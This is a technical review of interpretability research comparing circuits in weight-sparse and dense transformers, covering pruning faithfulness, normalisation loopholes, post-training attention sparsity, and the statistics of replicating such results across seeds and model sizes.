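In February 2026, another researcher published a replication that used English instead of code. The researcher trained the models on SimpleStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and wrote three new tasks. The replication measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of edges, which removes the automatic advantage sparse models have when edges are counted.

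| Task | What the model must do | Were circuits smaller in sparse models? |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Choose "he" or "she" to match a name | Yes |
| Two names | Choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names | Yes |
| Questions | End a sentence with a question mark or a full stop | In only two of the sparse models, and by less |

The replication therefore supports the original claim on two tasks, and more weakly on the third. This is encouraging because the language, the tasks and the unit of measurement had all changed. But with only three tasks instead of 20, the replication can't show how often exceptions like the third occur.

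The pruning differed only in that the researcher set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, because this usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss.

### Circuits that the full model does not use

A circuit is faithful if it works the way the full model does. A small circuit that performs well can still be unfaithful, as the same researcher showed with a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the circuit had to produce "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model trained on ordinary stories has no reason to do this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task was smaller, at about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

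This happens because a learned mask chooses, from thousands of nodes, the deletions that lower the loss. If two nodes normally cancel each other out, for instance, deleting one releases the effect of the other, and the search can use that effect. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness, but argued that it was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because replacing activations with unusual values should harm performance more often than it helps. That is plausible for deletions chosen at random, but less so for deletions chosen to lower the loss.

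Some circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. After pruning, it attended equally to every token, but it still worked because the remaining value coordinates responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Other nodes changed roles, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.

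The clearest failure was on the task with two names. In the examples used for pruning, the names always had opposite genders, so a model could get the right pronoun either by matching the first name or by picking the opposite of the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, compared with 89% when the genders differed, so it must mostly have used the first method. The researcher then pruned this model 100 times, with different starting masks and data orders. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced a circuit that gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, because it used the second method, which the full model did not rely on.

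It is unclear how far these criticisms apply to the original study. The replication zeroed deleted nodes, and its author later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. The successful prediction about long lists also supports at least one of the original circuits.

The researcher concluded that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and say little about whether sparse training is worthwhile. This seems right, but the flaw affects the evidence for sparse training, because the sixteenfold ratio compares two circuits found by the same method. The ratio might hold under a better method if pruning exaggerates simplicity equally in sparse and dense models, but it is biased if the search can find false shortcuts more easily in one kind of model. One could check this by running the nonsense task on both kinds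 of model and comparing the circuit sizes. If the sparse model needed a sixteenth of the edges even for the nonsense task, that would suggest the ratio has little to do with what the models learned.

### How normalisation lets a pruned model cheat

Layer normalisation is one source of false circuits. Before each layer and before the final prediction, it divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size, so that large and small vectors end up on the same scale. Deleting nodes usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains.

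Suppose the vector before the final prediction has length 100 in the full model, and its component in favour of the right answer is 10. After normalisation, the component is 10/100 = 0.10. A pruned model keeps only a fifth of that component, 2, but its vector has shrunk to length 10. Its normalised component is 2/10 = 0.20, twice that of the full model. The circuit left after pruning therefore appears to explain the whole behaviour, even though it keeps only a fifth of the original component.

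To prevent this, one can save the scale that the full model uses on each prompt and apply it to the pruned model. In the example, the component would then be 2/100 = 0.02, and the search would have to keep more nodes. In the replication, this made the circuits much larger at the same loss. The circuits from the wider of two models also handled names of the same gender better, but those from the narrower model did worse. Normalisation is therefore only part of the problem.

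Fitting a scale to the output scores after pruning creates a similar loophole, because multiplying the scores by a large number can turn a slight preference into a confident answer. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general. Fixing the normalisation would help less if the final scale could still be fitted.

### Whether sparse and dense models share a circuit

Even without such loopholes, two circuits can look alike or different depending on how they are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained a dense transformer and four weight-sparse versions, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the weights at zero. All five had the same dimensions, optimiser settings and budget of 5 billion tokens. The models learned to predict the next step in short logical proofs generated from fixed rules. The researchers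 then trained the models further with reinforcement learning and compared circuits in the dense and 75%-sparse versions.

The overlap between the dense and sparse models was low, and sometimes close to chance, when Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections, but high when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. Many heads had equal scores, though, and the overlap fell sharply when they chose at random among the tied heads. A fixed rule for ties, such as taking the lowest head number first, tends to pick the same numbers in any two models. The high overlap is therefore poor evidence that the two models use the same heads.

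### Testing weights one at a time

Circuits depend on the chosen task, so a July 2026 study asked instead whether individual weights have a clear role across all kinds of text. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), the researchers used a language model to describe when each weight matters. The method goes as follows:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
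2. Show these places to a language model, which writes short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit".
3. Run the model with the weight active only where a rule applies, and calculate the share r of the lost performance that this restores.
4. Run it with the weight active only where the rule does not apply, and calculate the restored share v.
5. Score the rule as the smaller of r and 1 − v, and count the weight as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

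The score is hard to reach by luck. A rule that applies to a random share p of the tokens restores about p of the performance, and its opposite restores about 1 − p. Its score is therefore about p, and the method rejects any rule that applies to more than half of the tokens. With about 100 attempts per weight, some rules will still fit the first sample by chance, so the researchers retested the rules on new text.

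In the latest version of the study, 12% to 31% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models pass, while the share in two dense models falls almost to zero once the researchers discard unreliable rules. The workshop abstract gave 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones. The percentages mean little on their own, because changing the language model that writes the rules moved them by up to 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

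Of the four models, only the sparse and dense models trained on SimpleStories form a controlled pair, since they also share an architecture. The sparse model in this pair scored higher, and this is the result that is relevant to sparsity. The other two are the original sparse model, trained on Python, and Pythia-70M, a dense model trained on varied text. A gap between them could come from the data, since code may well follow simpler rules than prose.

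A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one usually changes very little, and a rule describing such a tiny effect will mostly fit noise. Part of the gap therefore reflects the size of each weight's effect rather than how easy its role is to describe. But the gap was largest among weights with larger effects, where noise matters less, so this can't be the whole explanation. Comparing sparse and dense weights with equal effects would measure the rest of the gap.

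The test also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and its result depends on which rules are allowed. For one weight that helps to close strings in the Python model, the best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83.

### Pruning a trained vision transformer

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether deleting most of a trained model's weights makes its circuits simpler, which would be an easy way to get a readable model. The model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that classifies photographs. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of its weights using Wanda, a pruning method that removes the weights whose size multiplied by their typical input is smallest, and then trained the pruned models further to recover their accuracy.

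The further training is a confound, so Zhang gave a copy of the dense model the same finetuning without deleting anything. One measure of how well single neurons distinguish a class of image shows why this finetuned dense control matters:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original dense model | 0.853 |
| Finetuned dense control | 0.773 |
| Finetuned model with 70% of weights removed | 0.791 |

Compared with the original, the pruned model scores 0.062 lower, and pruning seems to have made its neurons less selective. But finetuning alone lowered the score by 0.080. Compared with the control, the pruned model scores 0.018 higher, so the sign of the effect is reversed. (In a second vision model, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score even relative to the control.)

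To find circuits, Zhang learned masks over 74,160 nodes, much as Gao and colleagues had, but changed the method in three ways. First, Zhang trained the circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. A circuit trained on the correct labels could score better by fixing the model's errors, which would make it less faithful to the model.

Second, the normalisation was clamped so that deleting nodes could not amplify the remaining ones. At each normalisation step, the model with deleted nodes divided by its own scale or the full model's, whichever was larger. Without the clamp, agreement with the full model fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for circuits in the dense model, but only from 0.74 to 0.70 for circuits in a model with 90% of its weights removed. Omitting the clamp would therefore have changed the comparison and could have made circuits in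 the weight-pruned models look smaller.

Third, Zhang compared circuits at matched fidelity, meaning that they reproduced their own models equally well. A circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to be less accurate. The measure of fidelity was Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a weak model recognises an alligator in only 30 of 100 images. A useless circuit that never outputs "alligator" agrees with the model on 70 images, but p_e is also 0.70, so κ is 0. For each class, Zhang found the model whose circuit had the lowest κ and trimmed the other models' circuits until their κ was only just as high.

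The table shows the average circuit size for 100 classes. Some models recovered by training on labelled images and others by distillation, which trained them to imitate the original model.

| Weights removed | Recovery | Share of nodes in circuit | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.0% | | |
| 70% | Distillation | 15.6% | +0.57 | 0.37 to 0.78 |
| 70% | Labels | 15.8% | +0.75 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
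| 90% | Distillation | 15.9% | +0.84 | 0.36 to 1.31 |
| 90% | Labels | 15.8% | +0.72 | 0.23 to 1.19 |

After Wanda pruning, the circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. For one of these models, a separate match that included the finetuned dense control showed that finetuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning added another 0.58. These are the recipe term and the term for the change of interest in the earlier decomposition, and here they have the same sign. Deleting weights by size alone, without taking their inputs into account, enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points.

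Counting weights instead of nodes would have led to the opposite conclusion. The circuits contained about a third as many weights after 70% pruning and a ninth as many after 90%. But the whole model had lost weights at a similar rate, and the circuits used at least as large a share of the remaining weights. A sparser model gets this advantage by definition, which also affects the sixteenfold ratio.

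The evidence that pruning fails to shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. The increases are only 4% to 6% of a circuit's size, and the intervals reflect variation between classes of image, not between repeated training runs. Mean ablation may also damage pruned models more. When Zhang disabled a random 10% of nodes, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the models with 70% of weights removed kept about half, and those with 90% removed kept almost none. Pruned models may therefore need larger circuits just to withstand the ablation. In a smaller test that replaced activations with those from other images, the distilled model with 90% of its weights removed no longer had clearly larger circuits.

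Another test supports the faithfulness of the dense model's circuits. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights without any recovery, then restored only those inside the circuit for one class. Across the classes, this undid 93% of the damage to the model's confidence in the right answer, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For alligators, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit brought it back to 92%. A circuit that scored well only because of the pruning method would probably fail this test.

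### Why pruning and sparse training may differ

Zhang's result is compatible with that of Gao and colleagues, because the two studies imposed sparsity at different times. Zhang suggests that a model trained under the constraint can organise its computation around the few connections it has. Pruning removes connections from a computation that formed without that constraint. Wanda also ranks weights without regard to task, so nothing in its ranking favours separating the circuits for different classes. Recovery training can adjust the surviving weights, but it starts from the old arrangement.

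This is plausible but untested, because the studies also differ in other ways, any of which could explain the contrast. One used language models and counted edges, with as few as one weight in 1,000 remaining. The other used image classifiers, counted nodes, with at least one in ten remaining, and clamped the normalisation. A direct test would train one architecture on the same data in three ways: dense throughout, sparse throughout, and dense followed by pruning and recovery. All three would use the same number of training tokens and the same method of measuring circuits.

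There is also evidence that small circuits don't require sparse training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model and approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the corresponding row of B define a new unit, which reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. The method adjusts A and B until their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on typical activations. Yan and colleagues compared their circuits with those from methods that train a replacement for part of the model, matching the replacements' losses to within 0.001. Their circuits usually needed fewer edges for the same performance. Rewriting W exactly as a product of two dense matrices did not give the same benefit, so the benefit depends on the sparse connections and not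 just the new units.

Pruning keeps the model's original neurons and coordinates, while this factorisation creates new units. The distinction also matters for the sixteenfold ratio, because Gao and colleagues measured dense models in their original neurons and coordinates, which may be a poor way to divide up a dense computation. Some of the gap might disappear if one first rewrote the dense model in better units. To that extent, the information would be just as compact in the dense model but harder to find, and sparse training would mainly save the work of looking for it.

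### Sparse attention added after training

A different approach makes attention sparse instead of the weights. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took two trained language models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, and added a gate to every attention connection between two tokens. The gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open depends on the query and key. Further training then minimised the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the loss:

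minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ

Here |A_l| is the number of open gates in layer l, CE is the loss on ordinary text, and τ is the limit on that loss. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below τ and eases when it is above. GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its connections open, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44% open, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

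The circuits also became smaller. On a copying task, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, and 9 heads for the sparse version's. Across the other tasks and both models, the circuits in the sparse versions had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

But the dense models in this comparison were the original releases, with no extra training. The sparse GPT-2 was trained for a further 1.2 million steps on sequences of 64 tokens, and the sparse OLMo for a further 400,000 steps on sequences of 512 tokens, a quarter of its original context length. Draye and colleagues did finetune a dense and a sparse version of a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the same 5 billion tokens. However, they compared these two only on retrieving information from long texts, which both did correctly about 92% of the time,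 and did not compare their circuits.

Extra training on short sequences could have changed the circuits. For example, a model that no longer sees long texts might stop using heads that served them. This is unlikely to explain a 97-fold reduction in connections. Most of that reduction probably comes from the penalty, since a model with only 0.22% of its connections open has few to put in a circuit. Extra training could more plausibly explain a 1.4-fold reduction in heads. Finetuning the dense control in Zhang's study changed circuit size only slightly, but the model and training recipe were different, so that result is a poor guide to what 1.2 million steps would do to GPT-2.

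A toy experiment in the same paper has a better baseline. Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one with the gates and penalty and one without. Both gave correct sums. The ordinary model spread its attention over many tokens. In the sparse model, the first layer attended to the digits to be added, and the second attended to the carried digit only when there was one. This suggests that the penalty can make attention easier to read even when both models start from scratch, at least for a simple task.

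For the language models, two more training runs would separate the effects of the extra training, the gates and the penalty. One would continue training the dense model for the same number of steps on the same text, and the other would add the gates but no penalty.

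## Repeating the comparison across seeds and sizes

Most of the comparisons discussed so far use a single trained model per architecture, so the seed alone might explain why one model has clearer heads or smaller circuits. An effect found at one model size may also disappear at another. These comparisons therefore need repeating with several seeds and at more than one size.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more models

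Suppose a researcher trains one standard model and one new model, then measures how much attention a certain type of head gives to the right word. Over 10,000 prompts, the average is 0.30 in the standard model and 0.35 in the new one, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts. Each average has a standard error of 0.4/√10,000 = 0.004, so the standard error of the difference is 0.0057. The gap of 0.05 is almost nine standard errors, so the p-value is tiny.

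That p-value is about these two models. It shows that they would still differ on new prompts of the same kind, but not that another pair of models would. That depends on how much the measure varies between training runs. Let σ_s be the standard deviation between runs and σ_p the standard deviation between prompts. With k models per architecture and n prompts per model, the standard error of the difference between architectures is

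SE = √[2(σ_s²/k + σ_p²/(kn))]

If σ_s is 0.05, one model per architecture gives a standard error of 0.071, so the gap of 0.05 is well within the noise. Even a million prompts would leave the standard error at 0.071, because more prompts shrink only the second term. Ten models per architecture with 100 prompts each would reduce it to 0.029, with a tenth as many measurements as the original one-model comparison.

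The trained model is therefore the unit of replication. The simplest sound analysis is to average over the prompts within each model, then compare the architectures using one number per model. Pooling 10,000 prompts from each of five models and treating them as 50,000 independent observations would repeat the original mistake.

### From one model to the procedure behind it

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact, which is a single trained model, from the procedure that produced it, including the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function. Most published results on BERT described a few released artifacts, so the researchers trained 25 more that differed only in seed.

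One measure of gender bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. It was the correlation between a model's tendency to link occupations with male or female pronouns and the real gender balance of those occupations. Sellam and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias with text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Training the existing models further on this text gave an average correlation of 0.256, and training 25 new models on it from scratch gave 0.192.

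To test this difference, they resampled the models and occupations with replacement 1,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference had the wrong sign.

| What they resampled | p |
|---|---|
| Models only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the models treats the 60 occupations in the test as the only ones of interest. The comparison needs enough seeds and enough test cases, because more of one can't make up for too few of the other.

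Further training also allowed a more sensitive test, because comparing each model with itself before the extra training removes much of the variation between seeds. The correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Different architectures usually can't start from the same weights, so Sellam and colleagues recommend treating runs of different architectures as unpaired. Using the same seed number for both doesn't pair them, as the study with 53 mismatched weight tensors showed.

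Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended the Pythia models in *PolyPythias* by training nine more seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions (Cohen's κ of about 0.5), so models with the same accuracy can get different questions right.

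Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. If one run in five fails this way, a group of three runs has a 49% chance of containing at least one failure. It is best to decide in advance how to identify failed runs from their loss, not their interpretability score, and to apply the same rule to both architectures. The results should also be reported with the failed runs included, since one architecture may cause more failures than the other.

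### What recurs from one seed to the next

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond: what they do, when they form, where they are, how they relate to other components, and where they lie in the space of weights or activations. Trott tested when and where previous-token heads form, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. Strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000 in every model. Its layer was less predictable, and in the 14-million-parameter models it varied between the third and fourth. A claim about which layer contains a head therefore needs more seeds than a claim that the head exists.

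*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* found a similar pattern in six runs of a two-layer model with two heads per layer, trained to look up values in a list. All six reached almost perfect accuracy and had their strongest retrieval head in the second layer. The head whose removal did the most damage was in the first layer in five runs and in the second layer in one. Induction in a two-layer model can only finish in the second layer, which makes the agreement on the retrieval head's layer less impressive.

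The timing varied much more. The score for copying the right value crossed its threshold for the first time in epoch 1 in one run and in epoch 93 in another. By epoch 50, four of the six runs had crossed it. A researcher with only one run per architecture could easily mistake such a difference for evidence that one architecture learns to copy sooner.

Circuit size is unstable even within one run. In the Pythia-160M run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy on indirect objects stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. But the share of prompts on which the best single head was sufficient fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set they found changed size twelve times. Part of the instability comes from the 90% threshold, because a drop from 91% to 89% in the best head's success rate raises the circuit size from one to two or more. The success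 rate of the best head, or of the best pair, would be a steadier measure for comparing architectures.

### The noise floor depends on the recipe and the measurement

The spread of a measure across seeds, with everything else fixed, is its noise floor. It can't simply be borrowed from another study. Bali and colleagues found that replacing the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, made heads in their deeper models more similar across seeds while barely changing perplexity. The gap between the most and least stable layers also grew with depth, so a deeper model may need more seeds. (Their 12-layer models had different training data and only five seeds, so the trend is clearest up to eight layers.)

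Some variation comes from the measurement rather than from training. The EAP-IG method finds noticeably different circuits in the same model when the prompts change. To measure this, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found with each. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), 77% to 87% of heads had the same role label from one draw to another.

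Random controls vary too. Xu repeated a random-head ablation with eight more randomly chosen sets of heads. In OLMo 1B the results had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, but in Pythia 1B they depended heavily on which heads were chosen. Xu recommends using at least five random sets when the effect is large or unexpected. These repetitions make the measurement of one model more precise, but they don't count as additional models.

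The two sources of noise can be separated by measuring one model several times. If s_train is the spread caused by training and s_meas the spread of a single measurement, the spread between models with m measurements each is

s = √(s_train² + s_meas²/m)

Suppose the spread across models measured once each is 0.05, and the spread across repeated measurements of one model is 0.03. The spread due to training is then √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04. Measuring each model more times cannot reduce the total spread below 0.04.

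### How many runs per architecture

A permutation test compares two groups of runs without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. Suppose five standard models and five new ones have one score each. If the architecture made no difference, each of the 252 ways to assign five of the ten scores to the new models would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference between the groups at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

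Even if all five new models beat all five standard ones, two of the 252 choices are equally extreme, the real one and the one with the new and standard labels swapped, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/252, or 0.008. The last column below shows the result of a rank-based version of the test if the worst new model falls just below the best standard one.

| Runs per architecture | Possible choices | Lowest two-sided p | p with one such overlap |
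|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

With three runs per architecture, this test can't give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the difference. A t-test can, but it assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution, and three values are too few to check that. Four runs are enough only if the groups don't overlap, so five is a more sensible minimum. A study that tests ten measures and corrects for all of them needs p below 0.005, which requires at least six runs per architecture.

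The groups don't have to be the same size. With three new models and ten standard ones, there are 286 ways to choose which three are labeled new, so the lowest possible two-sided p is 0.007. The *PolyPythias* runs could serve as the ten standard models if the new models follow the same recipe and differ from Pythia only in the change being tested.

These are minimums for a result without overlap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 0.05 level, a study needs roughly 16σ_s²/δ² runs per architecture, so five runs are enough only for large effects. The ten circuit sizes of He and colleagues have a standard deviation of 1.17 heads, so detecting a difference of one head would take about 22 runs per architecture, and two heads about six. The share of attention on the first token has a standard deviation of 0.20 across the three softmax models of Rizwan and colleagues, so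 detecting a difference of 0.1 would take more than 60 runs per architecture.

### Nineteen modifications under one recipe

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of whether architectural changes still improve performance outside the papers that proposed them. They tried more than 40 changes to a transformer with about 220 million parameters and found that many did not improve its performance in a shared setting. Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with larger models and 19 newer modifications (their count of 20 includes the baseline).

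All the models had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same recipe. The baseline was a typical modern transformer, with grouped-query attention rather than strictly standard attention. The score was average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three seeds of the baseline scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, which gives a noise floor of 0.21 points. Two modifications had three seeds each, and the other 17 had one.

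The table shows some of the results. The 1.2-billion-parameter column gives the difference from the baseline in multiples of that noise floor, and the 3-billion-parameter column gives it in percentage points.

| Modification | What it changes | At 1.2B | At 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises after the feed-forward layer instead of before it | +3.2 | Failed to train |
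| QK-Norm | Normalises queries and keys | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Also changes the feed-forward activation | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| AttnRes | Mixes the outputs of earlier layers | −29.5 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | Rescales scores before the softmax | −29.9 | Failed to train |
| Sigmoid attention | Scores each token independently | −77.7 | −18.03 |

Six modifications were more than two noise floors above the baseline, six were more than two below it, and seven were in between. After a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, only the improvements from Softpick and HybridNorm remained significant. HybridNorm then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

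All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline again. All seven comparisons use the same single baseline run, so they aren't independent, and an unlucky baseline would have made every modification look good. The smallest lead was 0.93 points, more than four times the noise floor at 1.2 billion parameters, so bad luck probably isn't the whole explanation, although nobody measured the noise floor at 3 billion.

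The ranking of the seven models changed considerably between the two sizes. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.27 (p ≈ 0.56), but the scores in their table give −0.43, which is also far from significant with seven models. The study shows that single runs with differences this small are a poor guide to which modification will help most. It doesn't show that small-scale rankings are useless, because either correlation is compatible with no relationship or with a moderate one.

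Sigmoid attention is the clearest example of why relying on loss can mislead. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. (The drops reported for the individual benchmarks average at most 11 points, so they don't account for the full 16.) On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero, so two models with similar loss can differ in whether they can look up a word in the context.

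The study measured performance and did not examine heads, features or circuits, so its lessons apply to interpretability only by analogy, and it is not evidence that interpretability findings fail to recur. For instance, the Softpick paper reports that Softpick eliminates attention sinks in models of up to 340 million parameters, but Zhao and colleagues did not check whether it also does so at 1.2 billion.

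The analogy may understate the noise in interpretability studies. An average over 12 benchmarks is unusually stable, and an interpretability score based on one task is more like a single benchmark. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different hardware with the same code and data order, the average changed by 0.01 points while one benchmark changed by 2.9.

### Checking the significance of the two survivors

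The following calculations are not in the paper. The z-score of 3.19 for HybridNorm divides its lead by the baseline's standard deviation, as if three runs had determined the baseline's mean and spread exactly. Both are estimates. If s is the estimated spread, the difference between one new run and the average of three baseline runs has a standard error of s√(1 + 1/3), so the appropriate statistic is

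t = 3.19/√(4/3) = 2.76

With three baseline runs, the test has 2 degrees of freedom. HybridNorm's two-sided p-value is about 0.11, which is not significant even before correcting for 19 tests. With so little information about the spread, a single run would have to be about 22 noise floors from the baseline to remain significant after the correction. AttnRes, SSMax and sigmoid attention all meet this threshold.

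The evidence for Softpick is better. Its three seeds scored 49.22%, 49.05% and 49.31%, each above all three baseline runs. Zhao and colleagues report p = 0.0053 from a t-test on these six values, which becomes 0.10 after multiplying by 19. The permutation test also gives 0.10, before any correction.

Pooling the spread of the three designs that had three seeds raises the degrees of freedom from 2 to 6, but it assumes that all designs are equally noisy. The corrected p-value is then about 0.01 for Softpick and 0.25 for HybridNorm. Softpick's improvement is probably real, but judging HybridNorm's would take more seeds.

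The noise floor may be too low. The paper's main text states that each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, but an appendix states that the data order was the same in every run. If the appendix is right, the true spread between independent runs could be larger than measured, which would shrink all the z-scores.

### How size can change an effect

A small model may lack the depth or capacity to form a mechanism that a larger one would. For example, attention looked worse than Mamba at recall with one layer but not with two. An architecture that provides a mechanism directly can therefore have a large advantage at small sizes, which disappears once the standard model is big enough to learn the mechanism. Effects can also change sign with size, or grow, as the gate's effect on attention sinks apparently did.

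Instability may appear only at larger sizes. HybridNorm trained well at 1.2 billion parameters and failed at 3 billion, and the failed runs in *PolyPythias* were all at its largest size. *PolyPythias* also reports that measures of what the models represent follow very similar curves at different sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. These correlations are high partly because most of the curves rise over the same stretch of training, and they don't show that the difference between two architectures will be the same at each size.

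The measure may also change with size simply because larger models have more heads. Trott found that the strongest previous-token head was stronger in larger Pythia models, but the maximum of a larger group tends to be higher. Counts of readable heads also tend to rise with the number of heads, so the share of heads that are readable is usually better for comparing sizes.

One run per size is especially risky when runs succeed or fail outright. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the runs formed one cluster with high accuracy and one with low accuracy. Depending on the seeds, a series with one run per size could show a sudden jump or a smooth rise. The average then describes hardly any of the models, so it is better to report how many runs succeeded. With five runs per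 group, even four successes against one is weak evidence of a difference, since an exact test gives p = 0.21.

### Estimating an interaction with size

In the earlier notation, the effect of an architecture at size n is E(r, n). The interaction between two sizes is

I = E(r, n₂) − E(r, n₁)

The invented example below gives the share of attention heads with a readable role. Each average comes from five runs, and the standard deviation between seeds is 5 percentage points.

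| Parameters | Standard | New | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| 20 million | 40% | 45% | +5 |

Each effect has a standard error of 5√(2/5) = 3.2 points. The effect is clearly above zero in the small models but not in the larger ones. That doesn't show that the effect shrank, because a noisy estimate of 5 could come from a true effect of 10. The interaction is 5 − 15 = −10, with a standard error of 5√(4/5) = 4.5 and a 95% interval from about −19.5 to −0.5. The effect probably shrank, but the size of the change is very uncertain. With three runs per average, the interval would run from −23 to +3.

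Estimating how much an architecture's effect changes with model size (an interaction) takes four times as many runs as estimating the effect at one size with the same precision. There are twice as many groups, and each must be twice as large. The conclusion can also depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. If a new design cuts an attention sink from 40% to 20% in small models and from 20% to 10% in large ones, the drop in large models is half as big in percentage points but the same as a ratio. Researchers should choose between these measures before seeing the results.

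A third size, say 80 million parameters, shows whether the trend is steady. The average change in effect per fourfold increase in size is half the difference between the effects at the smallest and largest sizes. With the same spread and five runs per average, this change has a standard error of 2.2 points. The bend in the trend, E(r, n₁) − 2E(r, n₂) + E(r, n₃), has a standard error of 7.7 points. These 30 runs could detect a steady decline of 5 points per step, but they could easily miss an effect that grows and then falls.

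### What small models still cannot tell

A trend across three small model sizes may not hold for a model a hundred times larger, because something new could happen in between. Experiments on small models can't rule this out.

It is also hard to tell which aspect of size causes a change. Zhao and colleagues' larger models had 28 layers and a width of 3,072, while their smaller ones had 24 layers and a width of 2,048. Both sizes trained on 23 billion tokens, about 19 per parameter for the smaller models and 8 for the larger. A modification that mainly speeds up learning might look better in the larger models only because they were further from convergence. Separating these explanations would require models that vary in depth at a fixed width, and runs of different lengths at each size.

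Two small architectures may both score zero because neither forms the mechanism of interest with any seed at any size tested. They may still differ in how likely they are to form it in larger models.

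## Planning a small study and wording its claim

A controlled comparison of small transformers can take as little as about half a day on one accelerator chip. Suppose a researcher has trained one model with two changes to attention and found that many of its heads have readable roles. The following plan tests whether the changes are responsible.

### The models and their cost

The researcher trains a standard model, an intermediate variant with the first change, and the new model with both changes. Each comes in two sizes, about 5 million and 20 million parameters excluding embeddings. With six layers of eight heads each, widths of 256 and 512 give roughly these sizes, and every model has 48 heads. If a change adds or removes weights, the researcher adjusts the width of the feed-forward layers to compensate. All models train on the same 500 million tokens.

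Each variant at each size first gets five tuning runs, at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, with one seed each. The researcher picks the rate with the lowest validation loss and trains five more models at that rate with fresh seeds. This makes 3 × 2 × (5 + 5) = 60 runs.

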